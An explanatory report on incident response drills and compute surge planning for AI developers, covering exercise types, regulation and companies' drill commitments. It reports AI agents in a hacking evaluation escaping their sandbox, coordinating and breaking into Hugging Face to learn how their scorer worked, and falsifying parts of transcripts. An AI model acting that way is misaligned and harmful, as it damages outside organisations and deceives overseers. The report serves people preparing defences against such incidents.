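# Readiness testing and drills for AI incident response and compute surge capacity

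## What an AI developer has to be ready for

Companies that train large AI models and run them for customers plan for two kinds of emergency. One is an incident, in which an AI system or an attack on one causes harm or creates a serious risk of it. The other is a sudden need for far more computing power than a task normally gets. The two often occur together, because finding out what a model did and repairing it can take a lot of computing power.

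Preparation usually begins with a response plan, a written document that sets out what triggers an emergency response, who leads it and what each team does. The plan divides the work into functions, each of which is one job, such as detecting the problem, rolling a model back to an earlier version or notifying a government. Computer security teams have written plans like this for decades. Organisations test their plans to see whether they would work, sometimes in a discussion around a table and sometimes in a full live rehearsal.

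### Three incidents

In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sort AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms that come from the systems themselves, through misuse or malfunction.

An AI developer has to be ready for someone to steal a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a study by that security company and the research institute RAND, which identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a 2025 paper on catching such thefts, points out that defenders benefit from the large size of weight files and from the predictability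 of a model's normal traffic, which is mostly text. But customers expect to make an enormous number of calls to the model every day, and a thief can hide stolen data in that traffic. The developer has to interrupt the copying before it finishes, because it can't switch off a complete copy that someone else holds.

In mass misuse, the model works as its developer built it, but people use it to do harm. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state running many accounts with one AI provider to orchestrate cyberattacks. How much the developer can do depends on how it released the model. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that a developer that hosts a model can see who is using it for what and can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights once they are published for download. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security vendor ThreatDown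 found more than 6,000 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face that their uploaders had labelled "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. These figures measure supply and interest rather than harm, and they come from a company that sells protection.

In the third example, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, acted outside their instructions during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had turned off the usual safeguards to see their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which they could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that server, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which they had guessed might hold material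 about the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This was a control incident, one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks limits its operator set. The term comes from guidance that NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published in October 2026. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in text the agent reads. Such an event may still be a serious incident, but it is not a control incident. The agencies call an event a "near-miss" if it stopped short of a control incident but presented a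 foreseeable or imminent risk of one. One event can also fall into two categories, as in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face, the target, had a break-in.

### Stages and roles

Traditional guidance, as NIST (2026) summarised it for a workshop on AI incidents, divides a response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The October guidance divides it slightly differently, into preparing, detecting, responding (mostly containment), recovering and reporting.

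An AI developer prepares for incidents by limiting what each agent can access, building ways to stop agents quickly and holding drills. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to list every key and account their AI systems hold, map where data flows and write down how each system fails. Saul then advises them to draw a containment decision tree, so that staff know in advance what they can isolate without breaking the service and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

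The agencies recommend detecting trouble by monitoring the model's reasoning and actions, the machines and the network, and by keeping the monitors out of the agents' reach. Somebody also has to decide that what was noticed matters. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that by late May an OpenAI team had spotted models reaching the open internet. OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). By then Hugging Face had found the intruder, contained it and published an account of the break-in, without knowing whose model it was.

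Containment stops the harm from spreading. Staff shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any passwords and keys the agents obtained, and save the evidence before they rebuild anything. During recovery, staff restore systems from copies they have verified. The agencies advise developers to check before a restart that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and to replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

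While doing all of this, developers also have to notify the people whose systems were harmed and, where the law requires it, governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes reporting from response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Reporting is a formal notification triggered by a defined event, while response is the work of containing the incident and recovering from it. The Forum cautions that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to deal with them.

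The incident commander is in charge of the response, declaring the incident and coordinating the teams. In the sample division of labour in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the commander answers for the decision to take a model offline, and engineers carry it out. Engineers also run the technical investigation and answer for it, consulting the commander. Legal and compliance staff answer for what the company tells outsiders, and the communications team writes and sends it. An organisation can divide the work differently, but it needs to settle beforehand who may switch off a model that customers are paying for, because arguing about it during an incident would use up the time the plan is meant to save. Outside lawyers, forensic specialists and government agencies may also join the response.

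A duty roster lists who must answer an alert at any given hour. In the July case, the agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. The company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI also now automatically pages its researchers and security engineers when a model takes dangerous or misaligned actions.

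### When the source of the harm is a model

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has handled an ordinary security breach. The first difference is speed. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours, going from one compromised machine to administrative control across several clusters. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

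So some containment has to happen without a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program, called a classifier, that detects when models try to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's revised plan is blunter. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, it provides for pausing certain activity if staff cannot resolve an alert quickly. Automatic stops also halt legitimate work when there is a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledged that the strict controls it imposed straight after the incident slowed its research.

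Security teams are used to cutting an infected computer off from the network, but an AI agent can have access to several tools and services, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that isolating one machine may not stop it. Other copies of the model may also be doing the same thing elsewhere. The OpenAI test launched tens of thousands of agents, and responders had to identify the minority that had found the message board.

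A developer also has to be ready to work out what happened. Engineers investigate a fault in ordinary software by trying to reproduce it, but a model can give different outputs under similar conditions, so a second run may show nothing wrong. The agencies therefore want developers to keep the weights, intermediate versions of the model and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Even good records need interpretation. In July OpenAI believed its agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. A month later, after reading the transcripts, METR concluded that they had gone there mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

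If an incident happened during training, a careless fix may reinforce the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to behave in ways that are harder to detect. The October guidance advises developers to design their recovery procedures to avoid both outcomes.

### Why a developer may need more compute

Compute is the processors, memory, networks and power used to train and run AI models. A developer normally commits most of its compute to customers, research and training runs, so for an urgent task it must either displace some of that work or find machines elsewhere. Compute surge capacity is the extra compute that a developer can put to work on an urgent task within a stated time. Time to capacity is the time from the decision to surge until the required compute is doing the required work, so servers that have power but lack the right software, data or permissions do not count.

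One reason a developer may need extra compute at short notice is to investigate or repair a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when the work would usually take days. METR's investigators had far more text than they could read, and relied on AI agents and on unusually generous access to OpenAI's models. The title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates an even larger search. Investigating causes requires more than reading. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. If the model needs repair, the developer may have to retrain it from an earlier version and repeat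 its safety tests before release.

A developer may also have to replace lost computing capacity. A data centre can lose power, or a cloud supplier can have an outage. Containing an attack can also reduce capacity, because compromised machines are out of use until staff rebuild them. The replacements then have to be machines the attacker has not reached, which rules out some of the spares a developer might have counted on.

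The remaining reason is that far more people than expected want to use a model, perhaps because a competitor's service has gone down. The extra compute must then serve ordinary requests, and the developer may have to choose which customers wait.

These needs can compete for the same hardware, for example when a developer loses a cluster to an intruder and needs its spare processors both to keep its service running and to examine what the intruder did. A self-check from the security training organisation SANS includes a question about whether a team has ever practised for two or more severe incidents in the same week.

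### A plan, equipment, trained people and readiness

People often call an organisation ready when they mean that it has a plan. A plan is a document, and it relies on equipment such as monitors, shutdown mechanisms and spare compute. Trained people know their functions and are on the duty roster. An auditor can check all of these by reading the plan, counting the machines and looking at the training records.

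Readiness is the probability that the organisation would carry out its plan well enough and fast enough if the emergency came now. No inspection can measure it directly, and it can fall while the documents stay the same, because staff leave and suppliers change their terms. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) quotes Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, who asks whether an organisation can spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it can shut that AI down fast. An organisation could not answer either question by showing someone its plan.

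Hugging Face had security procedures, computing equipment and skilled responders when the July intrusion came. Its team began the analysis by sending the attacker's commands to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which the company had not anticipated. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running this model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Without such a model, the same responders following the same procedures would have had to read 17,000 log entries largely unaided. A short test of the commercial models with a few old attack logs would probably have exposed the problem beforehand.

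## Kinds of exercise, from discussion to full rehearsal

Trying a few old attack logs on a commercial model would have been a very small exercise, perhaps an afternoon's work for one engineer. Other exercises take months to prepare and occupy every team in the plan for a night or longer. Larger exercises reveal problems that smaller ones miss, but they cost more, and a few have caused real emergencies.

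### What the kinds are called

The US government's general guide to exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), or HSEEP, covers seven types. Four are based on discussion. A seminar is a lecture or panel that introduces people to a plan. In a workshop, a group writes a document, such as a procedure or an agreement between two agencies to help each other. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency and the participants talk through what they would do. A game adds rules and often rival teams, and players see the consequences of their decisions.

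In the other three types, people act in real time. A drill tests a single function in a single organisation, and the organisers compare the result with a set standard. A functional exercise covers several functions, mostly at management level. Commanders receive reports and give orders under time pressure, but the people and equipment concerned usually stay where they are. In a full-scale exercise, the people and equipment are actually moved, and several organisations often take part.

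NIST's older guidance for computer systems, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), separates exercises, which are for plans and the people who carry them out, from tests, which are for equipment. Exercises are either tabletops or functional exercises, and in the functional kind staff do their jobs in a simulated setting. Tests use the real systems where feasible. A component test checks one piece of hardware or software, a system test checks a complete system, and a comprehensive test checks everything the plan relies on, for example by restarting a company's computing at a backup site.

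Organisations can mean different things by "full-scale exercise". In HSEEP, it deploys real resources but need not cover the whole plan. Grance and colleagues use "full-scale" for a functional exercise that covers the whole plan in a simulated setting. In this report, a full rehearsal is a live exercise of the whole plan, with all the teams that would take part in a real emergency. "Live" means that people do the work instead of describing it, whether on a copy of a system or on the one customers are using. A partial drill is a live exercise of one or a few functions, including HSEEP's drills, the smaller functional exercises and most of NIST's component and system tests. If a company announces that it has held a full-scale exercise, it's worth asking which functions its staff performed and on what equipment.

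Both guides recommend starting small. Grance and colleagues recommend training people first, then holding a tabletop exercise, then a functional exercise. They also recommend separate tabletops for senior managers and technical staff before a joint one. A tabletop typically lasts two to eight hours and takes one to three months to plan. A functional exercise lasts from several hours to several days, and planning usually starts three to six months ahead.

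### How organisers build and run an exercise

Organisers begin by deciding what they want to find out. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the technology company Booz Allen, told IT Brew that he asks clients why they want an exercise. A useful answer identifies a weakness, such as a poor plan for communicating in a crisis. In the same article, security researcher Brian Donohue warns that teams without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" without measurable results.

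Planners then turn the aim into one or more objectives that an observer can check. In HSEEP's example, the staff of an imaginary city must write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. An AI developer might require its duty staff to stop every copy of a particular agent within ten minutes of an alert.

The next step is to write the scenario, the story of the emergency. Grance and colleagues recommend a short one, because participants tend to spend their time picking apart a long, detailed one. Its writers should know the plan well, and they normally don't take part as players, since they know what is coming.

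The organisers also prepare injects, pieces of news they give the players during the exercise. One sample inject from Grance and colleagues is a message that the vehicle bringing the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant to energy companies, told Hurley of another, in which the chief information officer is stuck in an elevator. An inject like that tests whether a deputy can take over. The organisers put the injects in a timed list, each with its sender, recipient and expected response. They keep a few in reserve in case the players miss a step that the rest of the exercise depends on.

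During the exercise, controllers deliver the injects and keep things moving. Some of them play outsiders, such as a government official or an angry customer, usually by phone or email from another room. Evaluators watch what people do and write down when they do it, using a guide that lists the tasks and time limits. If the players get ahead of the script, HSEEP advises noting the time and letting them carry on.

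Everyone also needs to know what would end the exercise. A director stops it when time runs out or the players have met all the objectives, and immediately if a real emergency begins. For tests of equipment, Grance and colleagues also let any member of the test team call a halt if someone's safety, data security or the organisation's basic service is at risk. This matters because a junior engineer watching a graph may see trouble well before the director does.

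The players hold a debrief right after the exercise, while they still remember what confused them. Controllers and evaluators hold a separate one. The evaluators then put together a timeline, compare it with what the plan required and look for the cause of each failure. A finding that the team was slow because the contact list had old phone numbers is more useful than a finding that the team was slow, because someone can correct the list.

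These findings go into the after-action report, with a correction, an owner and a deadline for each problem. Grance and colleagues recommend that the test director tell management about any critical security or safety flaw immediately. Once the owners have made their corrections, the organisation should rerun the relevant part of the exercise to check that the corrections work.

### Withdrawing a model overnight

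In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers, days after releasing Fable 5 to the public. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut* reports that the US government had told the company to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone in order to comply. Any developer that hosts a model could face a similar demand, from a government or from its own safety team.

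Suppose a developer runs a model in four regions and learns at ten in the evening that it must withdraw the model worldwide by six the next morning. Under its plan, someone gives the order, engineers roll each region back to an earlier model, a records team saves the logs that investigators will need, and other staff notify customers and governments.

The company starts with a three-hour tabletop. The facilitator reads out the news and asks who gives the order. The head of security thinks the incident commander can do it. The commander thinks only the chief executive can cut off paying customers, and the lawyers want to read the largest contracts first. Then a controller adds an inject in which the chief executive is on a plane until morning. Under the plan, "leadership" decides, but nobody in the room knows who that is while the chief executive is away.

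A discussion is enough to find this sort of problem, and a short one may do. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In one of its scenarios, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool judging whether a politically explosive video is fake. Brennen says an incident policy should settle, among other things, who makes decisions during an incident. Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, since finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and somebody has to decide what the system does in the meantime.

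A tabletop doesn't test whether participants' answers are correct, though. When the facilitator asked about the rollback, the lead engineer said it would take 20 minutes in each region. Everyone believed this, including the engineer, and the group moved on.

A few weeks later, the engineers test the rollback in a partial drill, moving a small share of each region's traffic to the earlier model at a quiet hour. Three regions switch over within 20 minutes. In the fourth, the rollback tool stops with an error because staff there had moved the earlier model's files to new storage and nobody had updated the tool. The engineers fix the tool and repeat the drill, and all four regions switch. The engineer who wrote the tool then spends two hours checking that the earlier model is answering properly everywhere. The whole job takes two and a half hours, within the three-hour limit.

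The records team holds its own drill the following month and also finishes in two and a half hours. It too calls Maria, who knows where the regional logs are, and she helps for two hours.

Then the company runs a full rehearsal. Both teams call Maria within minutes of each other. She goes to the rollback first, so the records team waits two hours for her and finishes after four and a half hours, well past its limit. Nobody had decided which job should come first. Both teams called Maria out of habit and neither listed her on its roster, so comparing the rosters would not have revealed the clash. She had been free in each partial drill. A drill that combined these two functions would have exposed the problem, but someone would first have had to suspect that they needed testing together.

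### Exercises with and without notice

Organisers can announce an exercise in advance or start it without warning. If they announce it, people reread the plan, clear their calendars and make sure the most experienced person is on shift. An announced exercise is a good way to learn and a fair test of whether the team can do the job at all. A no-notice exercise also shows whether the alert reaches anyone and how well the plan works with whoever is on duty. This makes it a closer test of readiness, which is the ability to handle an emergency that starts now.

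People may mistake a no-notice drill for a real emergency. On January 13, 2018, one such drill led to a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile on phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives an early account of the incident for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

The night shift at the state's emergency agency had completed the drill that morning without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run it again on the day shift during the 8 a.m. changeover, because it would be hard to respond well then. The day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing shift, was not in place to supervise. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise",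 but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included the words "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal, who reported hearing only those words, sent the alert to the public at 8:07.

Officers used the same screen and login for test alerts and real ones. The confirmation prompt for both was "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and no second person had to approve sending it. The agency's director told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false, but the agency had never planned for a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels.

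Wiley could not say whether the officer had believed the missile was real, because the officer had refused to speak to the investigators. The FCC's final report concluded that the officer had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The report also recommended that emergency workers stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in exercises (WLRN, 2018).

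Hawaii's agency suspended its missile drills while it investigated. It decided that supervisors must know about every drill in advance and that two officers must approve every alert and test. It also wrote a correction message to have ready and asked its software supplier to make the test screens look different from the real ones. The agency can still run drills without warning the officers on duty with these changes in place. However, other emergency agencies told the FCC that they normally schedule drills and keep no-notice ones for special circumstances. Wiley thought that Hawaii's unusually large number of no-notice drills had made an error more likely.

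An AI developer's switch for withdrawing a model could cause the same confusion if its practice mode looked like its live mode. A reasonable compromise is to tell the supervisors the exact time, tell everyone else only that a drill will happen sometime that month, and begin each message by saying it is part of an exercise.

### Simulated and live systems

Engineers can practise on a copy of a system or on the live system that customers use. Mistakes on a copy harm nobody, and Grance and colleagues note that organisations sometimes choose a copy when they aren't confident that a test will succeed. But a copy is usually smaller than the original and carries no real traffic. It may also lack the forgotten connections to other services that often make a live system fail in unexpected ways.

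O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* describes a programme in which Google has deliberately caused failures in its own critical systems since 2006. Most of these tests go roughly as its engineers expect, but Google's *Emergency Response* recounts one that didn't. Engineers blocked all access to a test database, one of a hundred databases, to find out which services had come to depend on it. They had reviewed the test thoroughly and believed its scope was well defined, but within minutes people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems.

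The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but the rollback, which they had never tried in a test environment, failed. They used another method, which they had already tested, to restore access to the backup copies of the database while developers worked on the faulty software that had let the problem spread. Every service was working again within an hour. The team had also not followed the company's incident response process, which was only a few weeks old and which many staff had not yet learned.

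The test did uncover a serious fault, and the people who had triggered it were at their desks and knew what they had just changed. Google's main argument for live testing is that it is better for a system to fail under these conditions than at two on a Saturday morning with most of the staff away. The argument is good when engineers can reverse the damage quickly. In another case from the same account, Google's staff were testing the automation that retires old servers and sent it the same request twice. A bug caused the automation to queue every machine in Google's smaller server installations worldwide for disk erasure. Engineers moved the traffic to larger sites within an hour but needed three days to restore most of the lost capacity.

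Even when it goes well, a live exercise takes skilled people away from their work and may slow the service or hold computers idle. It can also leave fewer people free to deal with a real incident that starts at the same time. For exercises with physical risks, HSEEP advises having medical staff on hand who take no part in the exercise. An AI developer could likewise keep a few responders out of a full rehearsal, although the rehearsal would then not involve the whole response team.

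Other safeguards limit how far a mistake can spread. Google now requires its engineers to test the rollback procedure thoroughly before any live test on that scale. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* compares trying a risky recovery method for the first time in an outage to climbing a ladder for the first time in a fire. Grance and colleagues recommend avoiding peak periods and warning anyone the test might affect, for example with a recorded message on the help desk's phone line. They also suggest combining tests with work that is already needed, such as moving a server or restoring a backup, so that the organisation takes the risk only once.

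For the overnight withdrawal, this would mean practising the rollback first on a copy, then on a small share of traffic in one region, then on all of that region's traffic, and finally everywhere. Before each step, the engineers would write down how many failed requests they will accept before they stop. Some parts of the plan should stay simulated even in a full rehearsal. No one needs to delete the withdrawn model's files to show that they can, and a controller can play the government official who takes the overnight call.

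## What AI developers are asked to rehearse and what they disclose

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to rehearse its response to an incident. US agencies have recommended drills since October 2026, and a few developers have promised in writing to hold them. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Only one, the Chinese developer Z.ai, reported in the index's survey that it had held a full live drill in the previous 12 months.

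### What the US agencies recommend

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the American guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that the four companies disclosed between July and October, and thinks the real number is probably above 80.

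*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses "super intelligence" or "SI", now the US government's preferred term for AI. In a single sentence on drills, the agencies recommend that developers run drills and simulations to prepare for control incidents and for detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting them.

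The sentence covers every stage of a response, but it doesn't specify how often a developer should hold a drill, whether anyone has to work on a real system, or what result counts as a pass. A company could follow it by holding an hour's discussion every three years or a full rehearsal every month.

The agencies do cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. The cited item covers finding improvements through tests and exercises, including those held with suppliers and other outside parties. For an AI developer, these parties would include the cloud companies whose machines it rents and the firms that run evaluations for it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A short joint exercise in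 which someone asked the partner to cut the connection and prove it was cut might have revealed that the machines were online.

A team needs a rule for judging how bad an incident is before it can practise escalating it. The agencies want developers to set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They say severity depends on factors such as what the agents did and how much they affected systems inside or outside the company, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Without a common scale, two developers can both report passing a drill for a "severe" incident even if they rehearsed very different events.

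Inside one company, the score determines who is called at night. A useful drill would therefore give the duty staff an ambiguous signal, such as an agent reaching a single website it should not have been able to access, and check whether they score it high enough for someone to be called. OpenAI had such a signal in May, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

A developer could rehearse several of the other practices. The agencies recommend a control policy that lists scenarios and the intended response to each, with software to enforce it automatically. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. An evaluator could test the channel by having a stranger write to the public address on a Saturday night and timing how long the message takes to reach the incident commander.

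Developers should also have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or is tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These shutdowns seem especially worth rehearsing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, CyberScoop reports. Switching off one of those monitors during a drill would show whether the agents also stop or keep running unmonitored.

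The agencies give more specific guidance on testing after an incident than before one. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, staff should check monitors and shutdown mechanisms before a restart, document the decision and the risk they are accepting, and prepare an after-action report. A developer could also run the monitor and shutdown checks every quarter as a partial drill.

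Under the guidance, a training run, evaluation or deployment should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. A drill that ends when the engineers have stopped the agents leaves out the leaders' decision about whether to resume, which may be the hardest one because the company loses research time with every day of delay.

The agencies also want independent auditors to assess controls, monitoring and detection. CyberScoop reports that critics of OpenAI and Anthropic object to the companies' reliance on a small group of little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. The critics have a point about exercises, because incident response firms know from experience how a response goes wrong. But METR knows how models behave and how to interpret what they write, so a rehearsal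 of a control incident probably needs both kinds of expertise.

A TechRadar article instead criticises the guidance for addressing the companies whose agents escape and neglecting the organisations the agents break into. About half of the summer's incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Inviting every potential victim to a drill would be impractical, but a developer could ask one or two companies to play victims, receive its warning and judge whether they could have acted on it.

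More detailed advice may follow. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, and MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as an area for future work.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must track, document and report serious incidents. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days if it causes a death, and 15 days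 if it causes other serious harm, such as harm to people's health. They also agree to keep a security team that can handle breaches and to have outsiders test their defences, but they don't have to rehearse their response to an AI incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to show that they have tested their response. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

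New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. The Vanguard USA notes that a bill in the US Senate would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

These deadlines give companies an indirect reason to rehearse. To file a report, a company has to establish what happened, decide whether the event meets the legal definition, find the right official and get the text approved. A company that has never done this will struggle to do it accurately in 24 hours, particularly if it serves customers in Europe and both states and has to send three different reports.

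SB 53 may also discourage developers from writing about drills. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't. If the framework promises a yearly drill, the developer is legally bound to hold it, but there is no penalty for leaving the promise out. This is a guess about motives, though a company lawyer would surely notice the difference.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the agencies' voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If they are right, a developer that has never held a drill may have to explain why to an insurer or a court well before any legislature requires drills.

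### OpenAI's drills clause and its incident plan

OpenAI explicitly committed to safety drills in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It made its Preparedness team, which studied severe risks from its models, responsible for managing them. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from several parts of the company, was to call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted staff to practise their default responses to foreseeable emergencies so that they would not have to devise them in a hurry. It also wanted to learn how those responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture.

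The word "recommended" in the clause left room to skip a year, and OpenAI didn't define a safety drill, so a tabletop exercise would have been enough. But the clause did give a team the job and set an interval, so an employee or a journalist could ask when the last drill had taken place. Few public documents about AI incidents are detailed enough to allow such a specific question.

OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. The five main sections of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contain no clause on safety drills. They explain which risks the company tracks, how it measures a model's capabilities and what safeguards a model needs before release. The Safety Advisory Group remains, but its main job is to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

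The closest thing to an exercise in those sections is stress testing, in which OpenAI or outside experts try to get past a model's safeguards. Such tests are valuable for checking whether a safeguard holds, but they don't show what staff would do if it failed, as a drill would. A company could pass all its own stress tests and still have nobody on duty who knows how to withdraw the model.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, outlines the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan (AIRP). OpenAI wrote the framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code, among other laws. A possible incident may come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and alert the right teams. Response teams look for the cause, scope and impact,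 and contain the harm if necessary. The plan also covers longer-term repairs and a check on whether the company must report the incident to an authority.

In this outline, OpenAI doesn't mention exercising the plan, and it gives no severity levels, no time limits for the steps before external reporting and no title for the person in charge. The published outline is only about two pages long, so the AIRP itself may contain all of these. OpenAI doesn't commit to reviewing even real events, saying only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed".

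OpenAI also has a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, and an exercise could check how the two plans work together. An event like the one in July could fall under both, and it is unclear from the outline which would take priority. If the safety and security teams each open an incident, each may assume the other is preserving the logs or calling the victim.

AI developers may well be better rehearsed for security incidents than for model misbehaviour. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard, and supports it with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor checks whether controls worked over a period of months. Security auditors commonly ask for evidence that a company has tested its incident and recovery plans. But they assess the protection of systems and data, so a company could satisfy them without ever practising how to respond to a misbehaving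 model.

### What other developers have published

Anthropic made a comparable promise in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024. It promised to write procedures for pausing a training run, for handling a security incident involving model weights, and for handling severe jailbreaks, in which users find ways around a model's safeguards. It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready for such scenarios. It did not say how often it would run them, but its scenarios, which included cutting off access to a model in an emergency, were more concrete than anything in OpenAI's clause. The company has since moved to version 3.0 of the policy. When the Future of Life Institute asked about emergency response in 2026, Anthropic supplied links to that policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework and its transparency pages, but did not say whether it had held an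 exercise.

In early versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used "response plan" to mean a plan it would draw up when tests showed a model approaching a dangerous level of capability. That is a decision about safeguards, which the company might have weeks to make, whereas a response plan for an incident has to exist before the incident. Google DeepMind told the institute that everything its current framework requires is in operation, but an outsider can learn little from that about whether anyone has rehearsed an emergency.

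The institute also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives. Participants in a tabletop exercise would quickly have to answer that question.

xAI, in the risk management framework it published in August 2025, listed steps it might take if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. It would notify law enforcement, cut off the user accounts involved and, if it had no better option, temporarily shut down the system. These are recognisable functions of a response plan, and a team could drill each of them. But the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment. Without a trigger, staff could be perfectly able to shut the system down and still not know when they were supposed to.

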